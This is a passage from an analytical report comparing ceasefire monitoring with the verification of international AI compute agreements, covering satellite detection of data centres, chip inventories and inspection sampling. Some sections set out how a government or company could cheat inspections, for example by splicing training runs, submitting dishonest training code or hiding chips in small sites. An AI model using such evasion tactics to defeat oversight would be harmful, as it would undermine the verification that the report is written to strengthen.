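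Verjee studies how monitors work from day to day in four conflicts (Kosovo, South Sudan, Sri Lanka and Ukraine) and traces the steps by which their work could change what the parties do. He does not estimate an average effect or compare success rates, so he avoids the selection problem but cannot say how often each process occurs. He accepts the correlation that Fortna and others found, but objects that they treat monitoring as either present or absent, and so explain little about how it works or how the parties react to it.

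Monitoring therefore probably helps on average, since the statistical relationship appears in both interstate and civil wars and remains after some adjustment for how hard each case was. But the size of the benefit is uncertain, and the average effect is weak evidence of whether monitoring would help in a new kind of agreement. How monitoring is supposed to change behaviour is a more useful guide.

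### Reassurance, deterrence, accidents and reputation

Two armies may both prefer a ceasefire to war, but each may fear that the other is using it to prepare an attack. Each then has a reason to prepare too, which the other will notice. Monitors can break this cycle by showing each side that the other is keeping its promises. Accepting monitors is also some evidence of sincerity, because a party that plans to cheat has more to lose by letting them in. If that is right, sincere parties are more likely to accept monitors, which makes the effect of monitoring harder to measure but helps the parties judge whom to trust.

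Monitoring reassures the parties only if it shows that they are complying. If monitors accurately report that one side is moving guns forward, the other side has more reason to distrust it. Verjee cites the political scientist Dan Lindley, who argued that more information and greater transparency do not necessarily build confidence.

Deterrence works by making parties expect to lose more from a violation than they would gain. Suppose capturing a hill is worth 10 units to a commander, and he would lose 50 if monitors reported the attack and other countries punished his side. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, his expected loss is 5, so the attack is worthwhile, but with a 40 per cent chance it is 20, so it is not. If other countries would not punish his side, his expected loss is zero however good the monitors are.

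South Sudan came close to that last case. Buchanan and colleagues write that monitoring there seems to have done little to change patterns of violence, because even serious violations had no meaningful consequences. Verjee, who advised the mediators and later helped set up the body overseeing the peace agreement, argues that shortcomings in the monitoring contributed to the agreement's collapse in 2016. His involvement gives him detailed knowledge but also a personal stake in explaining what went wrong.

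Monitors can also keep accidents from becoming battles. A soldier may fire without orders, or a patrol may cross a line by mistake at night. If a monitor quickly finds out what happened and tells both commanders, the side that was hit has less reason to retaliate. This works without punishment, but only if commanders on both sides want the ceasefire to continue.

Damage to a party's reputation can deter violations without a vote or a court ruling. A government or rebel group may lose allies, donors or public support when a trusted monitor reports that it broke an agreement. Verjee analysed 99 press releases from the missions in Kosovo and Sri Lanka and found that monitors praised the parties as well as condemning them, and used several other ways to persuade them. It is harder to know whether this changed anyone's behaviour, and a party that controls its own media can dismiss a critical report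 or blame its opponent.

### What cameras and drones changed in Ukraine

*Do Eyes in the Sky Ensure Peace on the Ground?* (2023), which Verjee wrote with Valerie Sticher, examines the OSCE mission in Ukraine before Russia's full-scale invasion. It concludes that cameras, drones and satellite images let the mission see much more but had little effect on the parties' behaviour. No other ceasefire mission had used so much technology, so if better detection were enough to deter violations, it should have deterred them there.

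In theory, monitoring equipment could strengthen deterrence and help contain accidents. The paper adds that a party can show good faith by accepting cameras and not tampering with them.

Little of this happened in Ukraine. Both sides shot at the mission's drones, so neither built up a record of leaving them alone. The technology raised the chance of detecting a violation, and the mission could document it in detail, but the mission did not impose penalties, and the penalty for a violation stayed close to zero. Verjee concludes that even very sophisticated tools may have little effect when other countries will not or cannot act on the evidence.

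This is one case, and nobody can know how many violations there would have been without the equipment. Still, it suggests that better sensors may not make up for weak consequences. Cameras and drones are most likely to improve compliance when the parties already want the ceasefire to last, or when somebody is prepared to act on the pictures.

### How sensors can lead to new violations

Verjee argues that remote sensing can cause ceasefire violations. He identifies four ways this can happen, based on 52 interviews and written exchanges with former monitors.

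Sensors give a party that resents the monitors another way to resist them without hurting anyone, and attacking a sensor is less risky than attacking a human monitor. In 2017, for example, small-arms fire in eastern Ukraine destroyed a camera that the OSCE had just installed.

New equipment also tempts the parties to test it. A commander may want to know whether a drone can identify a tank under trees or how soon the mission will report it. The mission will not tell him, so the surest way to find out is to put a tank there and wait for the report. He may have no immediate plan to attack, and may even want to know whether the monitors would catch his opponent doing the same.

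Relying on sensors can make a mission's older methods seem less important. If the parties come to believe that only pictures count as evidence, they may think they can get away with more where no camera is working and monitors have only their own eyes and ears. Violence may then move to those places.

Finally, resisting the sensors trains soldiers for later fighting. A unit that learns to jam or shoot down a monitor's drone can use the same skill against an enemy's drone.

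Some of these motives exist even when monitors use no technology. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Verjee suggests that a party may fire where monitors are sure to see it, to show its opponent that it is still willing to fight. It may stage incidents in one area to keep monitors away from another. It may also commit a minor violation to see whether anyone responds, before deciding whether to risk a serious one.

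Verjee presents these arguments as explanations of how monitoring could produce violations, and leaves it to later research to establish how often it does. His evidence on motives in Ukraine is also indirect, since it comes from the people who flew the drones and wrote the reports, not from the soldiers who shot at the drones. Some of the new violations, such as shooting a camera, are possible only because the monitoring equipment is there. They add to the mission's count, but the mission may still have done some good if the camera replaced a patrol that would have been in danger. The other effects are more serious, because people could die if violence moves to unwatched villages or an army learns to jam drones.

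Monitoring may provoke some violations and prevent more, so none of this contradicts the statistical result that monitored ceasefires last longer on average. But a rise in recorded violations after new sensors arrive can have at least three causes: the parties are behaving worse, the monitors are seeing more, or the parties are reacting to the sensors.

### Which of these effects would matter in an AI agreement?

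None of these writers discusses AI, so applying their findings to it is an inference. Monitoring an AI agreement would probably help most by reassuring the parties. If companies and countries race mainly because they are afraid to slow down alone, credible evidence that rivals are also holding back would remove one of their main reasons to race. Monitors would have to show that something is not happening, which UN inspectors in Iraq found very difficult, but a government that willingly opened its largest data centres would already be giving its rivals some evidence of its intentions.

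Correcting accidental violations would also matter, and may be easier than in a war. Two companies could honestly disagree about whether a limit on training compute covers failed runs, small experiments or the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, and one might exceed the limit by 3 per cent as a result. If a monitor explained this within days, a rival government would be less likely to conclude that the agreement had collapsed and start a prohibited run of its own. A company should also be able to document its mistake better than a soldier who fired in the dark, if it kept complete records that inspectors could trust.

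Violations of an AI agreement would be harder to deter than ceasefire violations, because the violator would gain more. Suppose a government values a prohibited model at 100 and the penalty for being caught at 150. Monitors would need more than a two-in-three chance of detecting the model for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. A commander caught seizing a hill also has to give it up, whereas a government that is penalized might keep the model. Better sensors alone would not solve this problem, but the parties could also raise the penalty or reduce what a violator gains, for example by making sure that it could not go on using the model.

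Concern for reputation would restrain companies more than governments. An AI company needs customers, investors and staff, many of whom might leave if a trusted monitor reported that it had secretly broken an international agreement. A government that ordered a secret training run for military reasons would worry less about its reputation, and might consider the result worth a scandal. A violation that nobody discovered would not damage the reputation of either.

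The side effects that Verjee describes could appear in data centres too. An operator might run a series of small undeclared jobs to learn which ones a power meter detects. It might disconnect a device and claim that it had failed, which would look much less serious than turning inspectors away. If inspectors stopped visiting buildings without devices, those buildings would be the obvious places to cheat. An operator that learned to disguise a small job would also be better at disguising a large one. Inspectors could reduce these risks by keeping the exact sensitivity of their equipment secret and by continuing to visit in person. But secrecy has a drawback, since the openness of the Sinai sensors helped make them acceptable to both governments.

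### Many small violations or one large training run

Ceasefires can survive a very large number of violations. The OSCE's camera figures imply that its mission in Ukraine had recorded about 1.4 million violations by April 2021. People died throughout that ceasefire, but it was far less violent than the war that followed. Even if the mission had missed half the shots, its account of which places were quiet would not have changed.

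An AI agreement meant to keep anyone from training a particularly dangerous model might fail if even one prohibited training run goes undetected. Suppose monitors catch 95 per cent of prohibited runs, which would be an excellent record for any ceasefire mission. If parties attempt ten runs and each is equally likely to be caught, independently of the others, the chance that at least one goes undetected is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would require monitors to catch about 99.5 per cent of runs.

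But many AI violations would also be gradual. By the earlier arithmetic, ten thousand AI chips of the 2023 generation would need about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors who came every 30 days and recognised the run would find it about a quarter finished at most, in time to stop it. A developer also has to carry out experiments before a large training run and reinforcement learning after it, and each of these gives monitors another chance to detect the violation.

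The parties could also set the limit well below the level they fear. If they thought the danger began at 10²⁷ operations and set the limit at 10²⁶, a violator with the same ten thousand chips would need more than three years to reach the dangerous level from nothing. Crossing the limit would then be more like moving a few guns into a forbidden zone than launching an attack. The other parties would have time to object, investigate and respond.

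Many other rules in an AI agreement could also remain effective despite small breaches. A company might report a shipment of chips a week late, omit a few hundred chips from a report by mistake, or start using a new model internally a day before a waiting period ends. Inspectors could have these breaches corrected without much harm.

The answer depends on how much computing power the violator has and how efficiently it can train AI models. With forty thousand chips, 10²⁶ operations would take about 29 days, so a violator could finish between two monthly inspections. With a hundred thousand chips, it could reach 10²⁷ in under four months. Better training methods would shrink the safety margin even without more chips. An agreement could therefore withstand small violations at first but become much less able to within a few years, unless the parties kept lowering the limit and inspecting more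 often.

Tolerating small violations also invites the kind of testing that Verjee describes. If inspectors find a hundred undeclared chips and nothing happens, the owner has some reason to expect that ten thousand would go unpunished too. But punishing every lapse severely is also risky, because Buchanan and colleagues warn that a focus on punishment can make parties defensive and lead them to withdraw their commitment.

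One way to manage this would be to respond to every violation but punish only some. A company that went 3 per cent over the limit on a declared run would have to stop, explain the error and correct its records. An undeclared run a tenth of that size should cause more alarm, because the company had tried to hide it.

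## What can be seen from a distance, in a ceasefire and in AI development?

Inspectors looking for undeclared training runs cannot visit every building in a country, so they need some way to decide where to go. If a state keeps them out, its rivals can rely only on what they observe from outside. Ceasefire monitors have faced both problems for decades and now have a wide choice of remote sensing equipment. Researchers have begun to use some of the same tools, mainly satellites, to find and measure AI data centres.

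### What ceasefire technology can detect

Grand-Clément reviewed more than 60 ceasefire agreements and interviewed 46 people for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and identified 18 technologies that could help monitor a ceasefire remotely. Fifteen collect data, and the table shows some of these. Two others, artificial intelligence and data fusion (combining data from different sources), help people analyse the data. The last is communications equipment.

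| Technology | What it can detect | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | People, vehicles and weapons | Narrow field of view; foliage and bad weather |
| Radar | Objects and their speed, day or night, in rain or fog | Needs a clear line of sight and expert operators |
| Satellites | Changes over time, such as new roads | Cloud; they pass over at predictable times |
| Acoustic sensors | Gunfire and artillery | Record every other sound too; easy to remove |
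| Infrasound sensors | Explosions, from sound too low for people to hear | Still prototypes for this use in 2022; rain, snow and severe cold |
| Seismic sensors | Vibrations from tanks or people | Range depends on the type of ground |
| Radio tags (RFID) | Which tagged items are in a store | Miss anything that nobody has tagged |
| Crowdsourcing | Events that people report by phone | Can put those people in danger |

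Grand-Clément writes that there are no examples of seismic sensors in ceasefire monitoring, but this overlooks the American network in the Sinai.

Like the Americans there, later missions have combined technologies to make up for the weaknesses of each. A motion sensor reacts to anything that moves, so the UN force in Cyprus has used cameras with built-in motion sensors, whose images show what set the sensor off. In 2011, satellite images from a monitoring project showed new roads in Abyei, a disputed region between Sudan and South Sudan. Local eyewitnesses confirmed what the images showed, which helped warn that armed forces were about to deploy there.

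Layering also provides a backup when one device fails, but only if the devices do not all fail for the same reason. If two sensors each independently miss a fifth of violations, both will miss only 4 per cent. But if both are cameras and the misses happen in fog, the second camera adds almost nothing.

The survey's most important conclusion is that technology suits monitoring better than verification. Most of the tools gather data, but judging an incident usually requires local knowledge and discussion with the parties. In eastern Ukraine, for example, the OSCE often had to send people to examine craters when the parties gave contradictory accounts of shelling, according to *Widening the ceasefire toolkit* (Dando, Egeland and Schutte, 2025). Most of the technologies are also better at monitoring large activities in the open than small or private ones.

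Kemp is more optimistic about some kinds of verification. He suggests that drones could check whether an army has withdrawn its heavy weapons, and that sensors around a weapons store could detect anything going in or out. For these tasks, monitors mostly need to know where an object is. Grand-Clément's conclusion applies better to incidents where monitors have to establish who did something and why.

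### Designs for a ceasefire in Ukraine

A future ceasefire in Ukraine would need much more technology than the OSCE mission had. Charap and colleagues at RAND measure the conflict line at about 3,300 kilometres, including rivers, coast and international borders. They estimate that monitoring it could take roughly 330,000 people, based on the number of peacekeepers per kilometre in past missions. That is more than the UN has deployed worldwide. They consider a deployment of that size impossible and conclude that remote sensors would have to do much of the monitoring.

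The estimate shows the scale of the problem but is not a good guide to how many people a mission would need. It works out at 100 peacekeepers per kilometre, whereas the OSCE had about 700 unarmed field monitors in eastern Ukraine, or fewer than two per kilometre. At that rate, 3,300 kilometres would need around 5,000 people, although the OSCE missed a great deal. Dando and colleagues report that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy has outlined missions of 15,000 to 50,000 monitors. Kemp, writing for the same centre, uses a shorter line because he counts only the front itself, which is just over 1,000 kilometres long.

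Both designs match the equipment to the terrain. In the northern forests, where trees would block ground sensors, Charap and colleagues would use satellites and tethered balloons. Over the open steppe in the east, they would fly long-range drones and hang radars from tethered balloons to trace fire back to its source. Cities would have fixed cameras and acoustic sensors, partly because residents may be afraid of drones, and buoys with cameras would mark boundaries on the water. Kemp proposes a similar system of 16 layers on land, in the air and at sea. He notes that remote cameras have already replaced some of the multinational force's Sinai observers on Tiran, a small island at the mouth of the Gulf of Aqaba.

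The layers would be useful only if somebody combined their results. Suppose a shell lands near a village at night. A radar might track it in flight, seismic sensors could time the explosion, and a drone could photograph the launch site. Analysts at what Charap and colleagues call a fusion centre would use AI to help combine this evidence and could send a patrol to the right field. Russia and Ukraine already have most of this equipment, so its purpose would be to give a neutral mission its own evidence.

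New sensors can also cause trouble under an old agreement. In *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems*, Bosack (2026) draws on the Korean demilitarised zone, a strip 240 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide. He used to help run the armistice commission of the UN Command, which is led by the US and is not a UN peacekeeping mission. He warns that if an agreement lists what may enter such a zone, a party may treat an unlisted drone as a violation in itself. A drone that loses contact with its operator may also drift across the boundary, and the other side may mistake new surveillance equipment for preparation for an attack. An AI agreement could avoid the same difficulty by including a procedure for approving new equipment.

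### Finding explosions from vibrations

Seismic and acoustic detection has advanced quickly since the UNIDIR survey. In 2022 NORSAR, a Norwegian research institute, located ordinary explosions in almost real time using seismometers near Kyiv that had been installed to detect nuclear tests.

An explosion sends waves through the ground at up to 8 kilometres a second and low-pitched sound through the air at about a third of a kilometre a second. At an instrument 100 kilometres away, the ground wave can arrive after 13 seconds and the sound after about five minutes, so the gap between them indicates the distance. Differences in arrival time across a group of instruments show the direction. NORSAR's software searched many possible locations for the one that best fit all the recordings.

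Between 24 February and 3 November 2022, it detected and located 1,282 explosions in an area of about 300 by 220 kilometres. The results agreed well with a public map of attacks compiled mostly from media reports, and included many attacks that the media had missed. The map could not confirm those extra detections, and quarry blasts produce similar signals, so the team screened the results by hand.

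Dando and colleagues argue that seismic monitoring would be a cheap base layer for monitoring a ceasefire in Ukraine. A good seismometer costs about $20,000, and monitors can put it in a bunker far from the front, where it is much harder to shoot than a camera. Two of the three authors work at NORSAR, so they have a stake in the method, but they are clear about its limits. It cannot detect rifle fire, and the existing instruments generally miss hand grenades and light mortars. Those instruments also cover the north and west of Ukraine better than the south and east, so a mission would have to install more.

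Seismic monitoring can establish that an explosion happened, but not who caused it. Seismologists helped show that explosions caused the September 2022 leaks in the Nord Stream gas pipelines, but they could not tell from their data who had planted the explosives.

### What a data centre looks like from outside

A large data centre is visible mainly because of the equipment around it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains in its *Methodology* how it finds and measures these sites. Its analysts look for rows of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the electricity grid. Together these distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

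The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of size. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans, and then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can use. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, which implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit was equivalent to about 212 megawatts.

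Analysts need to know which chips a data centre contains to estimate its computing capacity from its power. Satellite images do not show the chips, so Epoch AI relies on company statements or infers the type from who owns the site and which chips that company was buying at the time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre of that name in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equal to that of 81,000 H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023. By the earlier arithmetic, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. Its capacity is 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

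Construction is even easier to follow than operation, because clearing land and putting up walls change a large area. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its developer, Khazna. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows parts of the foundations still missing, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but a monitor who relied on its announcement would have misjudged the site's progress by months.

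Written records often contain details that satellite images miss. In the United States, permits for backup generators can state how many there are and how much power each can supply, and permit applications sometimes include floor plans. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that suppliers' documents could also lead inspectors to hidden sites, because a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. Chip sales can also show that a country has bought more chips than its known data centres could hold, a check similar to UNSCOM's material balance in Iraq.

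### How accurate are the estimates?

In a published test of its cooling model, Epoch AI's estimates were almost exactly right in the two cases where it knew the real cooling capacity. In the other cases, it compared its estimates with figures based on other evidence, such as the number of chips, and they came to between 77 and 118 per cent of those figures. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 megawatts, the true value should therefore usually be between about 71 and 140 megawatts.

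This is impressive for a method that starts with counting fans in a photograph, but the test somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit some of the same comparison figures, and its errors were larger before the adjustment. Misidentified equipment can cause much bigger mistakes. Analysts initially put a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They realised the error because the building was too small for that capacity. Some Amazon data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the model cannot measure them.

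Finding a site is a separate problem from measuring it. Epoch AI's public database began in November 2025 with just over a dozen sites. By September 2026 it had 86, with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. By 3 December the estimate was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States.

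Most of these discoveries also started with a news report, a company announcement or an existing database. Epoch AI learned from the press that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. Analysts then searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised buildings like Amazon's in Indiana. A government that wanted to hide a site would try to prevent those first clues. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that satellite images alone can reveal even very large data centres to someone who does not already know where they are. States would probably do better than a small research group because they have better satellites and their own informants. Epoch AI's accuracy figures, however, do not measure anyone's chance of finding a concealed site.

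### Training a model or serving users?

Even a perfect measurement of a data centre's size would not show whether it is being used for training or inference. Both use the same chips and, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), need comparable amounts of power. They differ more in how their power use varies over time. A training run keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, while the load from inference rises and falls with users' requests.

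Satellites cannot easily observe this difference. An ordinary image shows how many fans a cooling tower has but not how fast they are turning, and it captures only a moment. Heat images could show that a site is in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay at almost the same temperature all day because their chips never stop running. HotSat-2, a satellite launched in March 2026, can take heat images with pixels 3.5 metres across, which should be enough to pick out individual buildings. But a busy inference service or a data centre with no AI in it could also stay at a constant temperature.

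A meter on the power supply could reveal more. A training run repeats the same steps, which gives its power use a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes software that looks for this rhythm among a data centre's other work, and tests it on simulated measurements for lack of real ones from data centres. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used real measurements to separate training from inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy. However, they achieved this only by attaching a probe to a single chip, which would require an inspection inside the building rather than observation from a distance.

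### Small and scattered sites

Smaller data centres are harder to find because they can fit into existing buildings and may lack distinctive outdoor equipment. The Federation of American Scientists limits its method to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

A prohibited training run could fit into one of these smaller sites. Colossus, an older data centre that xAI built in Memphis, has about 200,000 AI chips and an expected capacity of 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the ten thousand chips in the earlier arithmetic would need only 15 megawatts, and neither group's method would reliably detect a building that small. An operator could also divide the chips among ten buildings of 1.5 megawatts each. Sending results between buildings would slow the training, but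 each building would look more ordinary.

The problem will get worse as chips improve. According to Epoch AI, the record for power in a single data centre has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled about every seven. At these rates, computing per megawatt at the largest sites doubles roughly every two years. A hidden building of the same size could therefore do twice as much computing two years later, even as more efficient training reduces the computing that a dangerous model requires.

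*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI. Six would use satellites to find hidden capacity, five would monitor power consumption, and five would protect whistleblowers. But the proposals include no assessment of whether these measures would still work as the limit on training compute falls and more actors become able to break it. Satellites would probably lose their value first because they depend most on the size of the site, whereas an employee can report a small data centre as easily as a large one.

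### Seeing an act and seeing a capacity

A tank in a buffer zone is a violation, but a large data centre usually is not. This is the most important difference between what ceasefire monitors and AI monitors can observe, though it depends partly on how the agreement defines a violation. The table's comparison is an inference from the evidence above.

| What an observer finds | What it shows | What remains unknown |
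|---|---|---|
| A tank in a buffer zone | A violation | Sometimes, whose tank it is |
| An explosion during a ceasefire | Probably a violation | Who caused it |
| A declared data centre of 300 megawatts | The capacity for large training runs | What its chips are computing |
| An undeclared data centre of 300 megawatts | A violation, if parties must declare such sites | Whether it has done anything else prohibited |
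| More chips sold than declared | An incomplete declaration | Where the missing chips are |

Ceasefire monitors often know that a violation occurred but not who committed it. A data centre has an owner and a fixed location, but outside observers usually cannot tell whether the work inside it breaks an agreement. Radar that traces a shell back to the gun that fired it can therefore almost complete the case for a ceasefire violation, while sharper images of a data centre's roof would add little evidence about the training inside.

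Ceasefires also contain rules about capacity. Negotiators can ban a gun from being parked 10 kilometres from the front, even if it has harmed no one there, because monitors can see where a gun is but not what its crew intends to do. An AI agreement could similarly require each party to declare every data centre above a certain size. An undeclared data centre would then be a violation even if it had never been used to train a model.

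In 2024 xAI was due to receive permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs taken from an aircraft the following spring showed 35. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a clear violation of what the company had permission to install. The photographs were strong evidence by themselves because the violation was the number of turbines, which are easy to count from the air. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

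The drawback is that such a rule doesn't prohibit the dangerous activity itself. A company could break it by failing to register a harmless data centre, or comply with it while carrying out a prohibited training run in a declared one. If undeclared sites became hard to hide, a government that wanted to cheat would have more reason to cheat inside its declared ones.

### Why capacity is still worth tracking

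If the parties to an agreement know how much computing capacity a country has, they can estimate the most computing it could do in secret. Suppose they are confident that a government has no more than 100,000 undeclared chips of the 2023 generation. Those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in 12 days, so the estimate would offer little reassurance if that were enough to produce a dangerous model. But 10²⁸ operations would take them more than three years. Tracking capacity is therefore most useful while dangerous models need far more computing than anyone could hide.

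Building a data centre also gives other governments warning. The Federation of American Scientists says a data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from planning to opening, and even the fastest of the largest projects take more than a year. Satellites can show the land being cleared near the start, so other governments could ask questions long before the chips arrive. Ceasefire monitors rarely get that much notice of an artillery attack. A government could shorten the warning by putting chips into an existing factory, but it would still need power and cooling for them.

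The third use is checking declarations and deciding which sites to inspect. Estimation error matters a good deal here. Suppose a party declares 300 megawatts for a data centre that can support 400. An outside estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.4 could be anywhere from about 286 to 560 megawatts, so it might well agree with the false declaration. At Colossus's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the undeclared 100 megawatts could power about 67,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in under three weeks. Satellites would catch a party that left out the whole building, but finding those chips would require someone to go inside and count.

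## What would inspectors have to do inside a data centre, and who would let them in?

Inspectors would have to count the chips in a data centre and find out what those chips have been computing, including before the visit. They would have to do this without learning how to build the models they are checking, or the owner would not want them there.

Three long reports describe how inspectors might check a data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, both plan for a well-resourced government that is trying to cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also assumes that developers will be able to split training among many small data centres with little loss. Scher and one of Baker's co-authors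 contributed to that report too, so the three are not fully independent.

### From declaration to verdict

Suppose a company declares a data centre with 10,000 AI chips and reports that it has used them for the past 30 days to train a model within the agreed limit. Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, the company would declare the chips it owns and every large job it has run on them. It would also submit its code, training data and finished model in a form that inspectors can test but not read.

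The list of hardware would resemble the itemised lists of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the agency's tools with possible AI equivalents. One of these equivalents is a confidential inventory of a data centre's chips, servers, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand it.

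Inspectors would then count the chips and make sure they stay where they are. They could check identification numbers against the list, seal the server cabinets and install cameras at the exits. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear facilities during construction to check them against the plans, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same in data centres to rule out hidden rooms.

A chip could also prove its location remotely by answering coded messages from servers at known places. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. But each chip would need a secret key to sign its replies, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

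Inspectors would next have to record what the chips do. They could attach recorders, called network taps, to the links between servers. A link that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps would have to keep random samples. Harack and colleagues also propose that networking devices produce cryptographic commitments, which are short codes calculated from the data passing through. The code does not reveal the data, but in practice nobody can alter the data and still get the same code. When the company later presents its records, inspectors can recalculate the code to check whether the records have been altered.

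With records that nobody can alter, inspectors can check last month's work as well as what is running when they arrive.

Inspectors would then re-run a sample of the work. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. Inspectors would choose two consecutive checkpoints at random, load the earlier one on separate computers, run the declared code on the declared data and check whether the result matches the later one. The match would only have to be close, because the same program can give slightly different results on different chips. To check inference, inspectors would send a random sample of past requests to the declared model and compare its answers with the original ones.

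Both sides have to trust the computers used for verification. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply and guard the machines, so they know the results are genuine. The inspected party would control the surrounding space and everything that leaves it, and might screen the room against radio signals and search the staff on their way out. Harack and colleagues propose that the parties build, maintain and guard a neutral data centre together.

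Re-running samples can show that the declared job took place, but not that it was the only one. Inspectors therefore have to compare the declared work with the total that the chips could have done. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. A chip of the 2023 generation can perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour in theory, but real programs achieve only part of that, a share called utilisation. One of the formulas that Baker and colleagues give is:

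chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (theoretical operations per hour × utilisation)

Suppose the declared job took 10²⁵ operations. At 40 per cent utilisation, it accounts for 6.9 million chip-hours, or 96 per cent of the total. But if the company reached 50 per cent, the job needed only 5.6 million, which leaves 1.6 million chip-hours unaccounted for, enough to run the whole site for a week. Baker and colleagues therefore advise inspectors to assume high utilisation, although this will sometimes cast suspicion on an honest company whose program was slow.

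An error of this size is tolerable at one site. At 50 per cent utilisation, the hidden week would yield about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so a site hiding one week a month would need nearly three years to complete a secret run of 10²⁶ operations. A government with 34 such sites could do it in a month if it could train one model across all of them.

### How an operator could pass the test dishonestly

Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments between checkpoints, and inspectors re-run 30 of them. If 100 segments are false, the inspectors have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. But a developer could join the first half of one genuine run to the second half of another. Only the segment at the join would then be false, and inspectors would have a 3 per cent chance of choosing it. Running a test that needs little compute on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights,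 would work better here.

A developer could also submit dishonest code, such as a "training" program that copies in weights computed elsewhere. Its results would reproduce perfectly in the inspectors' test, even though the developer could have used the real chips for something else. To make this harder, inspectors could require random starting weights and a random order for the training data. They could also check that each checkpoint has memorised the data it saw most recently.

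Researchers have tested these defences only in a few experiments. The random ordering also fails in some reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data during training. This gap is serious because so much of a model's capability now comes from reinforcement learning.

Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method for data centres that claim only to serve users. It would arrange the chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Answers to users could still get out, because text takes up little space. But in ordinary training, groups working on a model with 100 billion weights might need to exchange around 200 gigabytes at every step, which would take more than five hours at 10 megabytes a second. Inspectors could check the links without seeing any code. The permitted speed might have to fall, though, because developers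 are learning to train with less communication.

### Choosing which halls to inspect

Inspectors could not examine every room in this much detail. Suppose a country declares 50 data halls, 3 of which hide prohibited work, and inspectors choose 10 at random. They miss the first of the three if it is among the 40 halls they do not visit. They miss the second if it is among the 39 unvisited halls left out of 49, and the third if it is among the 38 left out of 48. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

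1 − (40/50 × 39/49 × 38/48) ≈ 50 per cent

If they inspect 20 halls, the chance rises to about 79 per cent. In general, if *k* of *N* halls hide prohibited work and inspectors visit *n* halls, the chance is 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* halls from *a*.

Repeated visits greatly improve the inspectors' chances. If they visit a new random set of 10 halls each month while the work continues, they have a 94 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the three within four months. Ten thousand chips at 50 per cent utilisation would need nearly eight months to perform 10²⁶ operations, so inspectors would probably visit one of the halls well before the run finished.

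The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise prohibited work whenever they enter the right hall. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance of success with 10 halls falls from 50 per cent to about 27 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the operator cannot predict which halls inspectors will choose, which inspectors in Iraq found hard to ensure.

The result applies only to the 50 halls on the list. Even if inspectors visit all 50, they will not see a hall in a building that the government never declared, because halls are chosen only from the list.

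### What inspectors could do now

The table gives the reports' own estimates of how soon each method could be ready.

| Method | What it still needs | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, with seals and cameras | Access to the buildings | Immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Rules that let staff speak safely | With little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues |
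| Network taps and other devices outside the chip | New devices, and a reliable way to match the data to a declared job | Perhaps several months to design, build and install, according to Harack and colleagues |
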